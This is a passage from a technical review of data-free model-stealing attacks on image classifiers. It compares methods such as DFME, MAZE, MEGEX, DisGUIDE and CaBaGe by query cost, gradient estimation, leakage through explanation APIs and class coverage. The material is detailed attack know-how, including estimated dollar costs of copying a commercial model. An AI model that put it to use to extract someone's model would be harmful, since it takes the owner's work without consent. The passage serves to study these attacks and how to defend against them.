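| IDEAL | 250,000 | $250 | 68.82% |
| QEDG | 30,000 | $30 | 43.86% |

The researchers trained their own victims and tuned their attacks differently, so the table is only a rough guide. But the attacks in it use every query to get a label and none to estimate a gradient, so the size of these budgets reflects how little the substitute learns from each synthetic image.

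Simple tasks need far fewer labels. Zhang and colleagues used IDEAL against a digit classifier running on Microsoft Azure and reached over 98% accuracy after 10,000 queries.

The victim must also return its real predictions for images that look nothing like its training data. Rosenthal and colleagues say that DisGUIDE's images do not resemble the victim's training images, and Pei and colleagues say that images from their method and earlier ones have no recognisable meaning. The attacker does not need to know the number of classes. Beetham and colleagues ran Dual Student with a substitute that gained an output whenever the victim returned a new label. With hard labels, it reached 74.95% on CIFAR-10, about four points less than when they gave it the number of classes in advance.

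## How much better does the attack work with the victim's true gradients?

Two groups have measured how much the victim's true gradients help an attack by running it once with them and once with estimates. Kariyappa and colleagues found that true gradients improved MAZE's accuracy by 3.8% on average. Miura and colleagues found that they raised DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 12 percentage points.

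### True gradients in MAZE

In their test, Kariyappa and colleagues let MAZE backpropagate through the victim only when it updated the generator. The average gain of 3.8% comes from runs with smaller budgets than in their main experiments: 1.25 million queries for FashionMNIST and SVHN, 10 million for GTSRB and 20 million for CIFAR-10. With 30 million queries, the gain was negligible.

MAZE estimates gradients using ten random directions per image, which on CIFAR-10 gives a typical cosine of only 0.057 with the true gradient. Kariyappa and colleagues' conclusion that these estimates are reasonably accurate therefore doesn't follow. A better conclusion is that MAZE can tolerate very inaccurate estimates if it has enough queries.

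The gain at 30 million queries could be small because the substitute has little left to learn. That is plausible on CIFAR-10, where MAZE's substitute came within 2.4 points of the victim's accuracy, but on GTSRB it was still nine points short with the same budget. Kariyappa and colleagues don't give separate results for each dataset at 30 million queries. If true gradients made no difference on GTSRB either, something else was limiting the substitute's accuracy there.

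The 3.8% may also include the benefit of extra training. With true gradients, an iteration needs 6 queries per image instead of 16, so the same query budget could allow 2.7 times as many iterations. Kariyappa and colleagues don't say whether they ran these extra iterations. If they did, more accurate gradients account for only part of the 3.8%.

### Gradients from a service that explains itself

A real attacker could get true gradients from a service that explains its predictions. MEGEX, the attack by Miura and colleagues, uses Vanilla Gradient explanations, which show how strongly each pixel affects the probability of each class. These explanations are the victim's input gradients, the only quantity the attacker cannot otherwise compute.

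MEGEX updates its generator as follows:

1. Generate an image, send it to the victim once, and receive the probabilities and the explanation.
2. Run the image through the substitute and backpropagate to get the substitute's input gradient.
3. Combine the two gradients with the chain rule to get the exact input gradient of the disagreement.
4. Backpropagate that gradient through the generator and update its weights.

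In the two-pixel example, where V = 3a + b and S = a + b, the explanation would be (3, 1). Adding the substitute's term, (−1, −1), gives the true gradient, (2, 0), after one query. Forward differences took two queries for a rough estimate and three for the exact answer.

With a real classifier, the attacker needs one more step, because DFME's loss compares logits and the explanation describes probabilities. The slope of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's slope divided by its value. If the probability of "dog" is 0.62 and its slope is −0.2, the slope of its logarithm is −0.2/0.62, or about −0.32. The attacker does this for every class and subtracts the average, as when recovering the logits. This requires an explanation for all ten classes, or 30,720 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image. A service that explained only its top answer would reveal much less.

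Miura and colleagues built MEGEX on DFME's published code and kept its networks and most of its settings. They ran each version five times with each loss and averaged the results. The victim models were 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 94.8% accurate on SVHN.

| Loss | Gradient | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | SVHN, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 distance | True (MEGEX) | 92.3% | 92.5% |
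| ℓ1 distance | Estimated (DFME) | 80.6% | 92.5% |
| KL divergence | True (MEGEX) | 72.1% | 89.9% |
| KL divergence | Estimated (DFME) | 72.1% | 89.7% |

True gradients made a large difference in only one of the four comparisons, CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 distance, where they helped most at the start. After 1 million queries, MEGEX had reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 33.6% for DFME. After 10 million, MEGEX was at 90.4% and DFME at 74.5%. This supports Fang and colleagues' view that the victim's gradient matters most early in training.

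In a 2024 version of MEGEX, which Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review in *SoK*, the attack needed only 2.5 million queries to match the 81.13% that DFME reached with 20 million. At the Amazon prices quoted earlier, this would reduce the cost from $16,200 to $2,200, if a prediction with an explanation cost no more than one without.

With the ℓ1 distance on SVHN, both attacks reached about 92% after only 500,000 queries, so better gradients could improve little. With the KL divergence on CIFAR-10, true gradients did not help despite plenty of room for improvement. Miura and colleagues think the gradients pointed in the right direction but were too small to train the generator well. Their size may not fully explain the result, because the generator was updated with Adam, a training method that largely compensates for uniformly small gradients.

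### Explanations that change the gradient

Services often process gradients before showing them, to make the explanations easier to read. In a 2022 follow-up, Miura and colleagues tested whether this processing protects the victim, and ran a white-box version of the attack for comparison. On CIFAR-10, MEGEX with unprocessed gradients reached high accuracy as early as the white-box version did, which is expected if its gradients are exact.

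SmoothGrad, one of the processed explanations, adds random noise to several copies of an image and averages their gradients. MEGEX reached only about 40% on CIFAR-10 when the service used one or ten copies, and about 60% with 25. DFME had done much better in the 2021 experiment, even with single-direction estimates.

The amount of noise probably explains this. Its standard deviation was a tenth of the image's range of pixel values, or 0.2 for an image that uses the full range from −1 to 1. Over 3,072 values, that moves the image a distance of about 11, whereas DFME's nudge moves it only 0.001. SmoothGrad therefore returns precise gradients for points far from the image. DFME's estimates are noisy but right on average for the image itself, so their errors can cancel over many images.

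The attack also combined the victim's smoothed gradient with the substitute's unsmoothed one. Even if the substitute were a perfect copy, the two terms would not cancel, and the generator would follow a nonzero gradient although the models agreed. An attacker might do better by smoothing the substitute's gradient in the same way.

Integrated Gradients, which Google Cloud offered as an explanation in 2022, adds up each pixel's gradients along a path from an all-zero image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the pixel's value. Miura and colleagues tried to recover the plain gradient by requesting explanations for an image and for a copy multiplied by 1 + α, where α is tiny, then dividing the difference between the explanations by α. The attack reached about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They attribute the low accuracy to the depth of the victim network, because their recovery method had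 worked only on shallow networks.

However, their formula for recovering the gradient is also wrong, because it multiplies each entry by the pixel's value. For example, if V = 3a, the explanation is 3a at a and 3a(1 + α) at (1 + α)a. The formula then gives 3a, but the gradient is 3. The result has the wrong sign wherever the pixel's value is negative. If the formula was used as printed, the experiment's failure is weak evidence that Integrated Gradients are safe to release.

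Miura and colleagues conclude from three datasets that harder tasks need more accurate gradients. On SVHN, every version worked, even one with an untrained generator. On FashionMNIST, DFME did about as well as MEGEX with exact gradients, and only the untrained generator and Integrated Gradients did clearly worse. But they used the KL divergence as the loss for FashionMNIST and the ℓ1 distance for CIFAR-10. Exact gradients had not helped on CIFAR-10 with the KL divergence either, so the loss could explain the FashionMNIST result as well as the easier task.

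### Gradients as extra training data

MEGEX uses explanations only to improve its generator, but an attacker can also train the substitute to reproduce them. Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Milli and colleagues, which showed that an attacker can recover all the weights of a linear model from a single input gradient. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units, Milli and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of gradient queries needed grows no faster than h log h. With labels alone, the number of queries needed grows at least as fast as d × h.

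In their experiments, a substitute for a small MNIST classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold, although the accuracy target was lower. Gradient queries provide more information because a label only identifies one of ten classes, while the gradient for an MNIST image contains 784 numbers for each class explained.

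Better synthetic images cannot explain these savings, because the attacker in this setting already has unlabelled data. An attacker who receives explanations could use them both to improve the generator and to train the substitute, so the MEGEX results may understate how much explanations help an attacker. Even with gradients, the attacker still needs suitable inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues note that when Milli and colleagues queried with noise, their attack worked on MNIST classifiers but not on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

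Oksuz and colleagues also report on an attack that trains the substitute on both predictions and explanations. The extra information again helped more on harder tasks. Compared with using predictions alone, it added at most 1.25 points on MNIST and 1.53 on FashionMNIST, but as much as 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100.

### Using more or fewer directions

An attacker without explanations can get a more accurate gradient estimate by measuring more random directions per image. Truong and colleagues tested how many queries DFME needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of directions. Dividing these query counts by the queries per iteration gives the approximate number of generator updates.

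| Directions per image (m) | Queries per iteration | Queries to reach 85% | Generator updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,792 | 10.04 million | 5,600 |
| 3 | 2,304 | 10.02 million | 4,300 |
| 5 | 2,816 | 16.33 million | 5,800 |
| 8 | 3,584 | 13.80 million | 3,900 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 20.00 million | 4,900 |

The attack took twice as many queries with ten directions as with one, mainly because each iteration used more of them. The number of updates changed much less and showed no clear trend. The attack needed more updates with five directions than with three or eight, so chance differences between runs were probably large.

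These results cover only a tiny part of the possible range of gradient accuracy, so they don't show that accuracy hardly matters. One direction captures about 0.03% of the gradient's squared length on average and ten capture about 0.3%, while an exact gradient captures all of it.

Kariyappa and colleagues ran a similar test of MAZE with 1, 5, 10 and 20 directions, using the same reduced budgets as in their true-gradient test. One direction worked best on FashionMNIST and SVHN, five on GTSRB and ten on CIFAR-10. On the easier tasks, using queries to train the substitute worked better than using them for more directions. On CIFAR-10, one direction allowed more than twice as many iterations as ten but produced a less accurate substitute.

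DFME did well on CIFAR-10 with one direction, but MAZE needed more. Truong and colleagues describe MAZE as unable to learn CIFAR-10 with a single direction, though the later version of the MAZE paper mentions only a loss of accuracy. The attacks differ in their loss function, how they update the generator and their use of stored images, and any of these could affect how well they tolerate noise.

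### Reversing the estimate at random

Truong and colleagues tested the effect of a gradient estimate's direction separately from its precision. When they reversed DFME's estimates at random half the time, the attack reached at most 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.1% with normal estimates.

Randomly reversing the gradient estimates doesn't change their length, the lines they lie on or the number of queries they take, but it makes them average out to zero instead of to the true gradient. The generator then changes at random instead of improving. DFME's success on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the very small part of each estimate that consistently points in the right direction.

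SmoothGrad's poor results fit this explanation. Its gradients are biased, so averaging over more images cannot fully correct them. An attacker can do better with a very noisy estimate that is correct on average.

### Why do the two true-gradient tests disagree?

The choice of baseline may explain much of the difference between a gain of 3.8% and one of almost 12 points. MEGEX's 92.3% is almost 12 points above Miura and colleagues' weaker rerun of DFME, but only 4.2 points above DFME's published 88.1%, a gain close to the 3.8% for MAZE.

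The 4.2-point figure isn't necessarily correct, though. Miura and colleagues ran both attacks with the same code and the same kind of victim, which is normally the fairer comparison. If something in their setup reduced DFME's accuracy, it may have reduced MEGEX's too. But noisy gradient estimates may be more sensitive than true gradients to small differences in setup, in which case the rerun exaggerates the usual benefit of true gradients. The published results don't show which figure is right.

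MAZE also starts from better gradient estimates. Estimates from ten directions have about three times the cosine similarity to the true gradients that estimates from one direction have, so MAZE has less to gain from using the true gradients. MAZE's results on CIFAR-10 support this explanation, but DFME's do not, since DFME needed about as many updates with ten directions as with one.

The loss is another likely cause. MAZE uses the KL divergence, and Miura and colleagues found no benefit from true gradients with that loss. But the loss can't be the full explanation either, because MAZE did gain something from true gradients, and its published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far above the 72.1% that Miura and colleagues got with the KL divergence. MAZE also trains repeatedly on stored images, which may make it less dependent on a good generator at every step.

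The settings may have favoured estimated gradients, because Miura and colleagues used DFME's learning rates, which Truong and colleagues had chosen for noisy gradients. Exact gradients might work better with larger steps, so MEGEX might have done better with its own tuning.

MEGEX also saves one query in seven, which allows about 13,000 iterations instead of 11,200. These 17% more iterations would probably add only a point or two, since DFME gained only 6.1 points when its query budget doubled from 10 million to 20 million.

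Restarted runs are also unlikely to explain the large gain. Miura and colleagues don't say which attack failed more often. If DFME did, which seems likely because its gradients are noisier, the restarts raised its average and made the benefit of true gradients look smaller.

Attacks from different papers are also hard to compare. In their review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks are comparable only if the attackers start with the same knowledge. They sort attacks into 24 groups by the data available, the type of output the victim returns and whether the attacker knows the victim's architecture. No group contains more than 11 papers, and a quarter are empty. MEGEX and DFME belong to different groups because MEGEX receives explanations.

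This is a good rule for deciding which attack is best, but measuring the value of a gradient requires comparing attackers who differ in exactly that respect. Everything else should stay the same. Oksuz and colleagues recommend this kind of test and express the value of an explanation as

Δ = M(with explanation) − M(without explanation)

where M is a measure of success, such as accuracy, for the same attack with the same background knowledge and query budget. By this standard, the comparison between MEGEX and Miura and colleagues' own rerun is more informative than the comparison with DFME's published score, despite the doubts about the rerun.

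### Is a more accurate gradient worth its cost?

In Miura and colleagues' experiment, exact gradients made each generator update far more effective. MEGEX reached 72.1% on CIFAR-10 after about 650 updates, whereas DFME took about 5,600 to reach 74.5%. By this rough comparison, one exact update did about as much as eight single-direction updates.

But measuring an exact gradient from outputs takes much more than eight times as many queries. Each image would need 3,073 queries for the gradient and 5 for training the substitute, compared with 7 in total for DFME. MEGEX used 1 million queries for 650 updates, which would take about 510 million this way. DFME reached a slightly higher accuracy with 10 million, so an attacker who needs more queries to get more accurate gradients does better with many rough estimates.

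More accurate gradients are a clear advantage only when the attacker can get them without many extra queries, either because the service reveals them or because the attacker's own models can supply a good replacement. The second option can work at least as well as MEGEX, which uses the victim's exact gradients. DisGUIDE, which trains two substitutes and gets no gradient from the victim, reached 94.02% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries. MEGEX reached 92.3% with the same number of queries and a victim of almost the same accuracy. DisGUIDE also uses stored images and encourages a balanced mix of classes, and these changes to the older attack may have helped more than knowing the victim's gradient exactly.

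## What else keeps synthetic data poor?

DisGUIDE stores old images and balances the classes to deal with weaknesses that a more accurate gradient might not fix. A generator can keep producing images from the same few classes, take a long time to produce anything useful, or change so quickly that the substitute forgets what it has learned. Some tasks are also harder to copy with artificial images.

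### Too few classes

The disagreement loss scores each image separately, so a batch of 256 images that all fall between "cat" and "dog" scores as well as a batch spread over ten classes if the two models disagree equally on each image. The generator can therefore settle on a few classes. Once the substitute has learned those images, the generator must move on, but it may move to another narrow set or later return to the first. An exact gradient of the same loss could simply lead the generator to the same images faster.

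Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, argue that class coverage is the critical factor in these attacks. They measure it by entropy,

H = −Σ αₖ ln αₖ

where αₖ is the victim's average probability for class k over a set of images. If the victim is certain that every image is a cat, H is 0. If ten classes are equally common, H is ln 10, or 2.30. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy. The table shows this number for six sets of queries, all sent to a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.0% accuracy.

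| Images sent to the victim | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 1.05 | 2.9 | 18.4% |
| SVHN | 1.10 | 3.0 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 3.3 | 32.8% |
| DB-DFMS (generated) | 1.95 | 7.0 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 8.7 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 92.5% |

Liu and colleagues train the generator in their own attack, DB-DFMS, only to raise the entropy of the substitute's average prediction over a batch. This objective doesn't reward disagreement and needs no gradient from the victim. With 20 million queries, DB-DFMS reached 88.5% accuracy and 92.1% fidelity, compared with 86.9% and 89.3% for DFME in the same tests.

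Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. Faces and house numbers had almost the same entropy, but house numbers gave twice the accuracy. DFME did nearly as well as DB-DFMS with much lower entropy, and Liu and colleagues accept that difficult images can also produce a good substitute. The training objective also lets the generator raise the entropy by making every image ambiguous, without making clear images of different classes. Two images that the substitute rates half cat and half dog have the same average prediction as one clear cat and one clear dog.

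MEGEX, the attack with exact gradients, did well on CIFAR-10 without a reward for class balance. So with ten classes, narrow coverage does not stop an attacker who has good gradients.

Gradients can also widen coverage directly if the objective includes it. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) trained a student on photographs of aircraft to copy a CIFAR-10 teacher. The teacher put nearly all the photographs in one class, and the student reached only 11.39% accuracy. Altering the photographs slightly to push them across the teacher's decision boundaries into other classes raised accuracy to 88.14%. This technique normally uses the teacher's gradients.

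### Why 100 classes are harder than 10

If a generator spreads a batch of 256 images evenly over ten classes, each class gets about 26. With 100 classes, each gets two or three, and if the classes are random, a typical batch will miss about eight of them. The query budget per class also shrinks tenfold, while the number of pairs of classes the substitute must distinguish rises from 45 to 4,950. Dual Student, which has no term for class balance, almost failed on CIFAR-100 with hard labels.

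Frank and Davis found the same difficulty without a generator. They trained students on 50,000 images of each kind, including shader images (abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs) and simple shapes (randomly coloured circles, squares and triangles). They chose the images so that the teacher's answers covered the classes as evenly as possible.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
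|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own data | 95.98% | 78.35% | 67.14% |
| Shader images | 94.02% | 73.27% | 56.89% |
| Simple shapes | 92.08% | 66.02% | 28.03% |
| Random noise | 69.24% | 22.09% | 5.37% |

Using shader images instead of the teacher's own data lowered accuracy by 2 points with ten classes, 5 with 100 and 10 with 200. With simple shapes, the drop grew from 4 points to 39. No one was training a generator, so a poor gradient cannot be the cause. Simple images probably vary too little to show how a teacher separates so many classes.

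*CaBaGe* addresses coverage in a real attack that builds on DisGUIDE. It stores labelled images separately for each class, draws equally from every class, and tends to discard images that its substitutes classify easily. Before each set of queries, it generates 1,000 candidates and sends only 250. It uses the substitutes' predictions to pick equal numbers from each class, and favours images on which those predictions differ.

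On CIFAR-100, when the victim returned probabilities, *CaBaGe* reached 75.96% accuracy, compared with 69.47% for DisGUIDE and 77.52% for the victim. It matched DisGUIDE's 10-million-query result with 2.43 million queries. Neither attack uses the victim's gradients, and *CaBaGe* came within two points of the victim, so true gradients could have added very little. When the victim returned only hard labels, *CaBaGe* reached 64.45%, about 13 points below the victim.

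It is hard to say which change helped most, because *CaBaGe* tests them one at a time only with smaller budgets, and not on CIFAR-100. In those tests, adding candidate selection raised average accuracy in seven settings and lowered it in six. The balanced store and multiple generators probably matter more.

The two experiments with true gradients do not settle the question for large numbers of classes, because the victims had ten classes in MEGEX and at most 43 in MAZE.

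### The slow start

An untrained generator produces images close to noise. The victim does return answers for these images, although *DiMEx* loosely calls the answers undefined. But they hardly vary. If the victim labels almost every noisy image "bird" or "frog", the attacker learns little about where the other eight classes are from a small change to one image, even if they can measure its effect exactly.

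Converting raw scores to probabilities can make the output look even flatter. Suppose a victim with two classes turns a raw score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Raising s by 0.01 raises the probability by 0.0025 when s is 0, but by only about 0.000003 when s is 8. DFME recovers the raw scores by taking logarithms, which undoes this effect if the service returns enough decimal places. Taking logarithms doesn't help if the raw score itself barely depends on the image.

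True gradients shorten the slow start, as MEGEX's early lead over DFME on CIFAR-10 showed. The victim's output around early images must therefore have a useful slope, so it is too strong to claim that even a correct gradient is little help, at least for this victim. Forward differences prolong the slow start because the errors in a rough estimate easily hide a weak slope.

Attacks that get their gradients from substitutes also start slowly. In hard-label tests by Nguyen and colleagues, DisGUIDE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged only 41.90% over its first 2.5 million queries. Results are much worse with smaller budgets. In *CaBaGe*'s tests, which allowed 250,000 hard-label queries against a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.85% accuracy, its own attack reached 26.03% and DisGUIDE reached 18.05%.

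IDEAL's published score for the same number of queries is higher, at 68.82%, but *CaBaGe* reports that IDEAL's code sends the victim many altered versions of each image and counts them as one query. For the CIFAR datasets, the true number of queries is 162 times the reported one, or about 40 million. At the Amazon prices quoted earlier, that would cost about $32,600 instead of $250. Without the extra queries, IDEAL reached only 20.40%, so its published score is not good evidence that an attacker can get past the slow start cheaply.

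### Forgetting and instability

The generator has to adapt as the substitute changes, but each generator update also changes the images the substitute trains on. Learning the new images can overwrite what the substitute learned from the old ones.

Experience replay, or retraining on stored images, reduces this forgetting. In Kariyappa and colleagues' tests of MAZE, replay produced an average gain of 7.3%, almost twice the 3.8% from true gradients. The comparison is rough because the true-gradient test used reduced budgets, but it suggests that how the attacker uses old answers can matter as much as gradient quality.

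The amount of replay matters too. *CaBaGe* reports a test that changed only one thing in DisGUIDE, training on 12 stored batches per round instead of three. With the same small query budget, accuracy rose from 19.39% to 64.01% against one SVHN victim and from 18.92% to 43.11% against one victim trained on a subset of ImageNet. The gains against some other victims were small. Where the gains were large, DisGUIDE had been making far too little use of the victim's answers it had already collected.

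Nguyen and colleagues try to make the images themselves change less. Their attack, MetaDFME, borrows from meta-learning, which trains a network so that a few further steps can adapt it to a new task. In each round, it trains the temporary copy of the generator for two steps, with the same goals as DisGUIDE's generator. After using the copy's images, it updates the permanent generator by the rule

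θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ)

where θ is the permanent generator's weights, θ′ is the copy's, and ε sets how far to move. If a weight is 1.00 in the permanent generator and 1.20 in the copy, and ε is 0.1, the new weight is 1.02. Changes that recur round after round build up in the permanent generator, while changes that suit only one round mostly fade.

The table shows average accuracy during each quarter of a budget of 10 million hard-label queries, with 95% confidence intervals.

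| Part of the budget | DisGUIDE, CIFAR-10 | MetaDFME, CIFAR-10 | DisGUIDE, CIFAR-100 | MetaDFME, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.90 ± 3.48% | 54.39 ± 5.50% | 12.94 ± 1.71% | 21.76 ± 3.27% |
| Second quarter | 61.20 ± 2.01% | 76.37 ± 0.46% | 27.39 ± 1.63% | 45.35 ± 0.63% |
| Third quarter | 73.40 ± 0.80% | 81.52 ± 0.25% | 38.21 ± 0.63% | 53.46 ± 0.29% |
| Last quarter | 80.94 ± 0.73% | 82.95 ± 0.35% | 46.47 ± 0.78% | 55.54 ± 0.18% |

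MetaDFME reached a final accuracy of 85.24% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on CIFAR-100, which is 3.4 and 6.2 points above DisGUIDE. It was less steady than DisGUIDE in the first quarter of the attack and steadier afterwards. Part of the later difference may be due to DisGUIDE's accuracy still rising quickly in the middle of the attack, since rising accuracy also widens the interval used to measure steadiness.

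The adaptation steps seem to matter. MetaDFME reached 81.00% on CIFAR-10 with one step, about the same as DisGUIDE, and 83.22% with five. But a slowly changing generator should make training steadier anyway, so a fairer test would also compare MetaDFME with DisGUIDE at a lower generator learning rate.

More accurate gradients are unlikely to fix the instability. DisGUIDE's generator loss depends only on the attacker's own models, so the attacker can compute its gradient exactly, but the substitute's accuracy still fluctuated widely.

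Synthetic data may also be poor because its pixel values are scaled differently from the victim's training images. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, DFME reached only 59.09% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, although Truong and colleagues had reported 89.9%. One difference is that Nguyen and colleagues did not scale the victim's training images to the range from −1 to 1, which the generator uses. They argue that an attacker would rarely know the victim's range. However, a service that accepts ordinary image files does its own scaling, so the mismatch may hurt attacks less in practice than in the laboratory.

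### The loss that trains the substitute

The choice of loss can lower the substitute's accuracy even when the generator does not use that loss. DB-DFMS trains its generator on entropy alone, yet Liu and colleagues found that using the KL divergence for the substitute lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.5% to 75.8%. That drop of 12.7 points is about as large as DFME's 11.4-point drop with the KL divergence, which Truong and colleagues attributed to the small gradients this loss gives the generator.

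This suggests that much of the damage in DFME happened while training the substitute. It would also explain why exact gradients did not help MEGEX on CIFAR-10 with the KL divergence. If the substitute learns poorly from the victim's answers, better images may not help much. MAZE may have done well with the same loss because replay gave its substitute more training.

### Harder tasks

Experiments with random noise show how much an attacker can learn about a task without any generator. They also disagree with one another.

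| Experiment | Random images | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Independent values from a bell curve | 84.1% | 10.0% |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | Samples from an Ising model | 51.86% | 10.17% |
| Liu and colleagues | Independent random pixels | 80.8% | 32.8% |
| Frank and Davis | Bell curve, then balanced, altered and blended | No figure | 69.24% |

In an Ising model, which comes from physics, each point in a grid takes one of two values and tends to match its neighbours, so the images are patchy instead of grainy. Truong and colleagues used noise with about the same average and spread as the normalised photographs their victim was trained on. The victims and substitutes also had different architectures, and any of these differences could have contributed to the 32-point gap on SVHN.

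The CIFAR-10 results vary even more. Liu and colleagues sent 20 million noise images, and their substitute did clearly better than chance. Frank and Davis started with 50,000, but they randomly distorted the images and blended them in pairs throughout 400 passes of training. The teacher labelled the altered images, so an attacker copying the procedure would need about 20 million queries. A substitute can therefore learn something about CIFAR-10 from noise, if the attacker sends enough of it with enough variation.

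Even so, SVHN was much easier than CIFAR-10 wherever researchers tested both. Image size does not explain the difference. Liu and colleagues also attacked a classifier that sorts 64 by 64 pixel photographs of faces into eight classes. These images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's, yet random noise gave a substitute with 70.6% accuracy, close to the victim's 76.9%. Perhaps some victims depend on simple features that even noise can trigger.

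MEGEX's results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN suggest that a true gradient helps more on harder tasks, though it does not make them easy.

### Realistic images and useful ones

The strange look of generated images does not seem to explain their poor results. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between DFME's images and CIFAR-10 photographs, even late in the attack. But a CIFAR-10 substitute learned less from real photographs of faces than from noise, and real photographs of aircraft did far worse than abstract shader patterns. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude in *Is Synthetic Data From Diffusion Models Ready for Knowledge Distillation?* that less faithful synthetic images are better for teaching.

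Even real, relevant and balanced images can make poor queries. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (Wen, Backes and Zhang, 2024) ranked CIFAR-10's training images by each one's estimated contribution to a model's accuracy, then used 1,000 queries to steal a victim model with 95.15% accuracy. The substitute reached 53.77% accuracy with the highest-ranked images and 33.29% with the lowest-ranked, although the lowest-ranked set had slightly better class balance.

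The low-ranked images also tended to lie closer to the victim's decision boundaries, as images from a generator trained to produce disagreement often do. Typical examples may be more useful than difficult ones when the budget is small. But the ranking did not carry over to other tasks. When Wen and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 victim with faces or Tiny ImageNet photographs, images ranked highly for their own task worked no better than the rest.

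Some image-like structure seems necessary. When Liu and colleagues removed the convolutional layers from their generator, the attack did no better than noise. Those layers make neighbouring pixels vary together, as they do in photographs, even if the resulting image shows nothing recognisable.

Training images that resemble the victim's own also need less added variety. Without distortion or blending, Frank and Davis' students scored 87.33% when trained on real CIFAR-10 images and only 31.84% when trained on shader images. Blending the images in pairs raised these scores to 95.00% and 92.20%. Unnatural images can therefore work almost as well as real ones, but only if the teacher labels a great many variations of them.

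Kariyappa and colleagues tested how much an attack improves when its synthetic images resemble the victim's training data. In a version of MAZE called MAZE-PD, the attacker has 100 of the victim's training images and trains the generator to match them as well as to cause disagreement between the victim and the clone. The generated images began to look like cars and traffic signs. To reach 90% of the victim's accuracy, MAZE-PD needed 10 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on GTSRB, while MAZE needed 30 million on each. Both versions estimate the victim's gradient in the same way, so MAZE-PD needed fewer queries because it had information about what the victim's images look like. Even a perfectly accurate gradient of the disagreement would not provide that information.

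## Can public images or pre-trained generators make up for the missing gradient?

The 100 training images in MAZE-PD act as an image prior, meaning outside knowledge of what images look like. An attacker can also get a prior from public photographs, computer-drawn shapes, or a generator that someone else has trained.

A generator trained on photographs narrows the attacker's search because it turns nearly any random input into an image with edges, surfaces and a background. The attacker therefore doesn't need the victim's gradient to get from noise to plausible images, and needs the victim only to label those images or, in some attacks, to score them.

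### What 100 real images are worth

MAZE-PD adds a third network, a critic, to MAZE. The critic learns to give real images higher scores than generated ones. The generator's loss becomes

L = −KL − λD(x)

where KL is the disagreement between victim and substitute, D(x) is the critic's score for the generated image, and λ is 10. The attacker owns the critic, so the gradient of the second term is exact and costs no queries. The first term still needs forward differences.

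Kariyappa and colleagues also found that MAZE-PD needed about half as many queries as MAZE on SVHN and less than a twelfth as many on FashionMNIST. The reduction was largest on GTSRB, where MAZE-PD needed only 1/24 as many, perhaps because traffic signs look so alike that a few examples represent them well.

These ratios are rough. The FashionMNIST ratio depends heavily on the 90% target, which is 81.94% accuracy. MAZE had already reached 81.9% with 5 million queries, and MAZE-PD needed 2.5 million, so the saving might have been only twofold with a slightly lower target.

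The 100 images are not enough by themselves. JBDA, an older attack that makes altered copies of its starting images, also began with 100 real examples, but its substitutes reached less than 30% of the victim's accuracy on SVHN, GTSRB and CIFAR-10. MAZE-PD reached 97 to 100% of the victim's accuracy on all four datasets, though it also sent far more queries.

### DFMS-HL: a prior without the victim's gradient

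An attacker who has none of the victim's images can train the generator on public ones. *DeGAN* (Addepalli, Nayak et al., 2019) does this for distillation, where the engineer can backpropagate through the teacher. It trains the generator to produce images that resemble the public photographs, that the teacher classifies confidently, and that together spread the teacher's predictions evenly across all classes. The last two objectives use the teacher's gradients.

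DFMS-HL, the 2022 attack by Sanyal and colleagues, puts the substitute in the teacher's place and drops the goal of confidence. (Addepalli and another of DeGAN's designers also worked on DFMS-HL.) The attack has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary generative adversarial network on the public images. This takes no queries.
2. Send the victim 50,000 images, some public and some generated, and train a first substitute on the labels.
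3. Retrain the generator with the loss below, using that substitute.
4. Send another 50,000 generated images and train a new substitute from scratch.
5. Alternate one generator update with one substitute update until the budget runs out.

The last step takes 8 million queries on CIFAR-10. The generator minimises the average of

log(1 − D(x)) + λ Σ αⱼ ln αⱼ

The first term, the adversarial loss, falls as generated images become harder to tell from public ones, since D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is a public image. The second term, the class-diversity loss, is the negative of the entropy defined earlier, except that αⱼ is the substitute's average probability for class j over a batch, not the victim's. The weight λ is 500 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100.

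The victim's output appears in neither term of the loss, so there is no missing factor to estimate. The discriminator and the substitute belong to the attacker, who can backpropagate through both. However, the loss doesn't reward disagreement between the substitute and the victim, so the generator isn't trained to find the substitute's mistakes. The loss also balances the classes according to the substitute's predictions, which may differ from the victim's. The first 50,000 labels are used to make those predictions tolerably accurate before the generator starts to depend on them.

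Sanyal and colleagues ran a test with drawn shapes and a small victim. When they stopped updating the discriminator, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 67.03% to 57.06% and the images degenerated. The diversity loss added about six points.

The choice of public images matters less than one might expect. The next table shows results against a CIFAR-10 victim that had 95.59% accuracy and returned only hard labels.

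| Images used as the prior | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|
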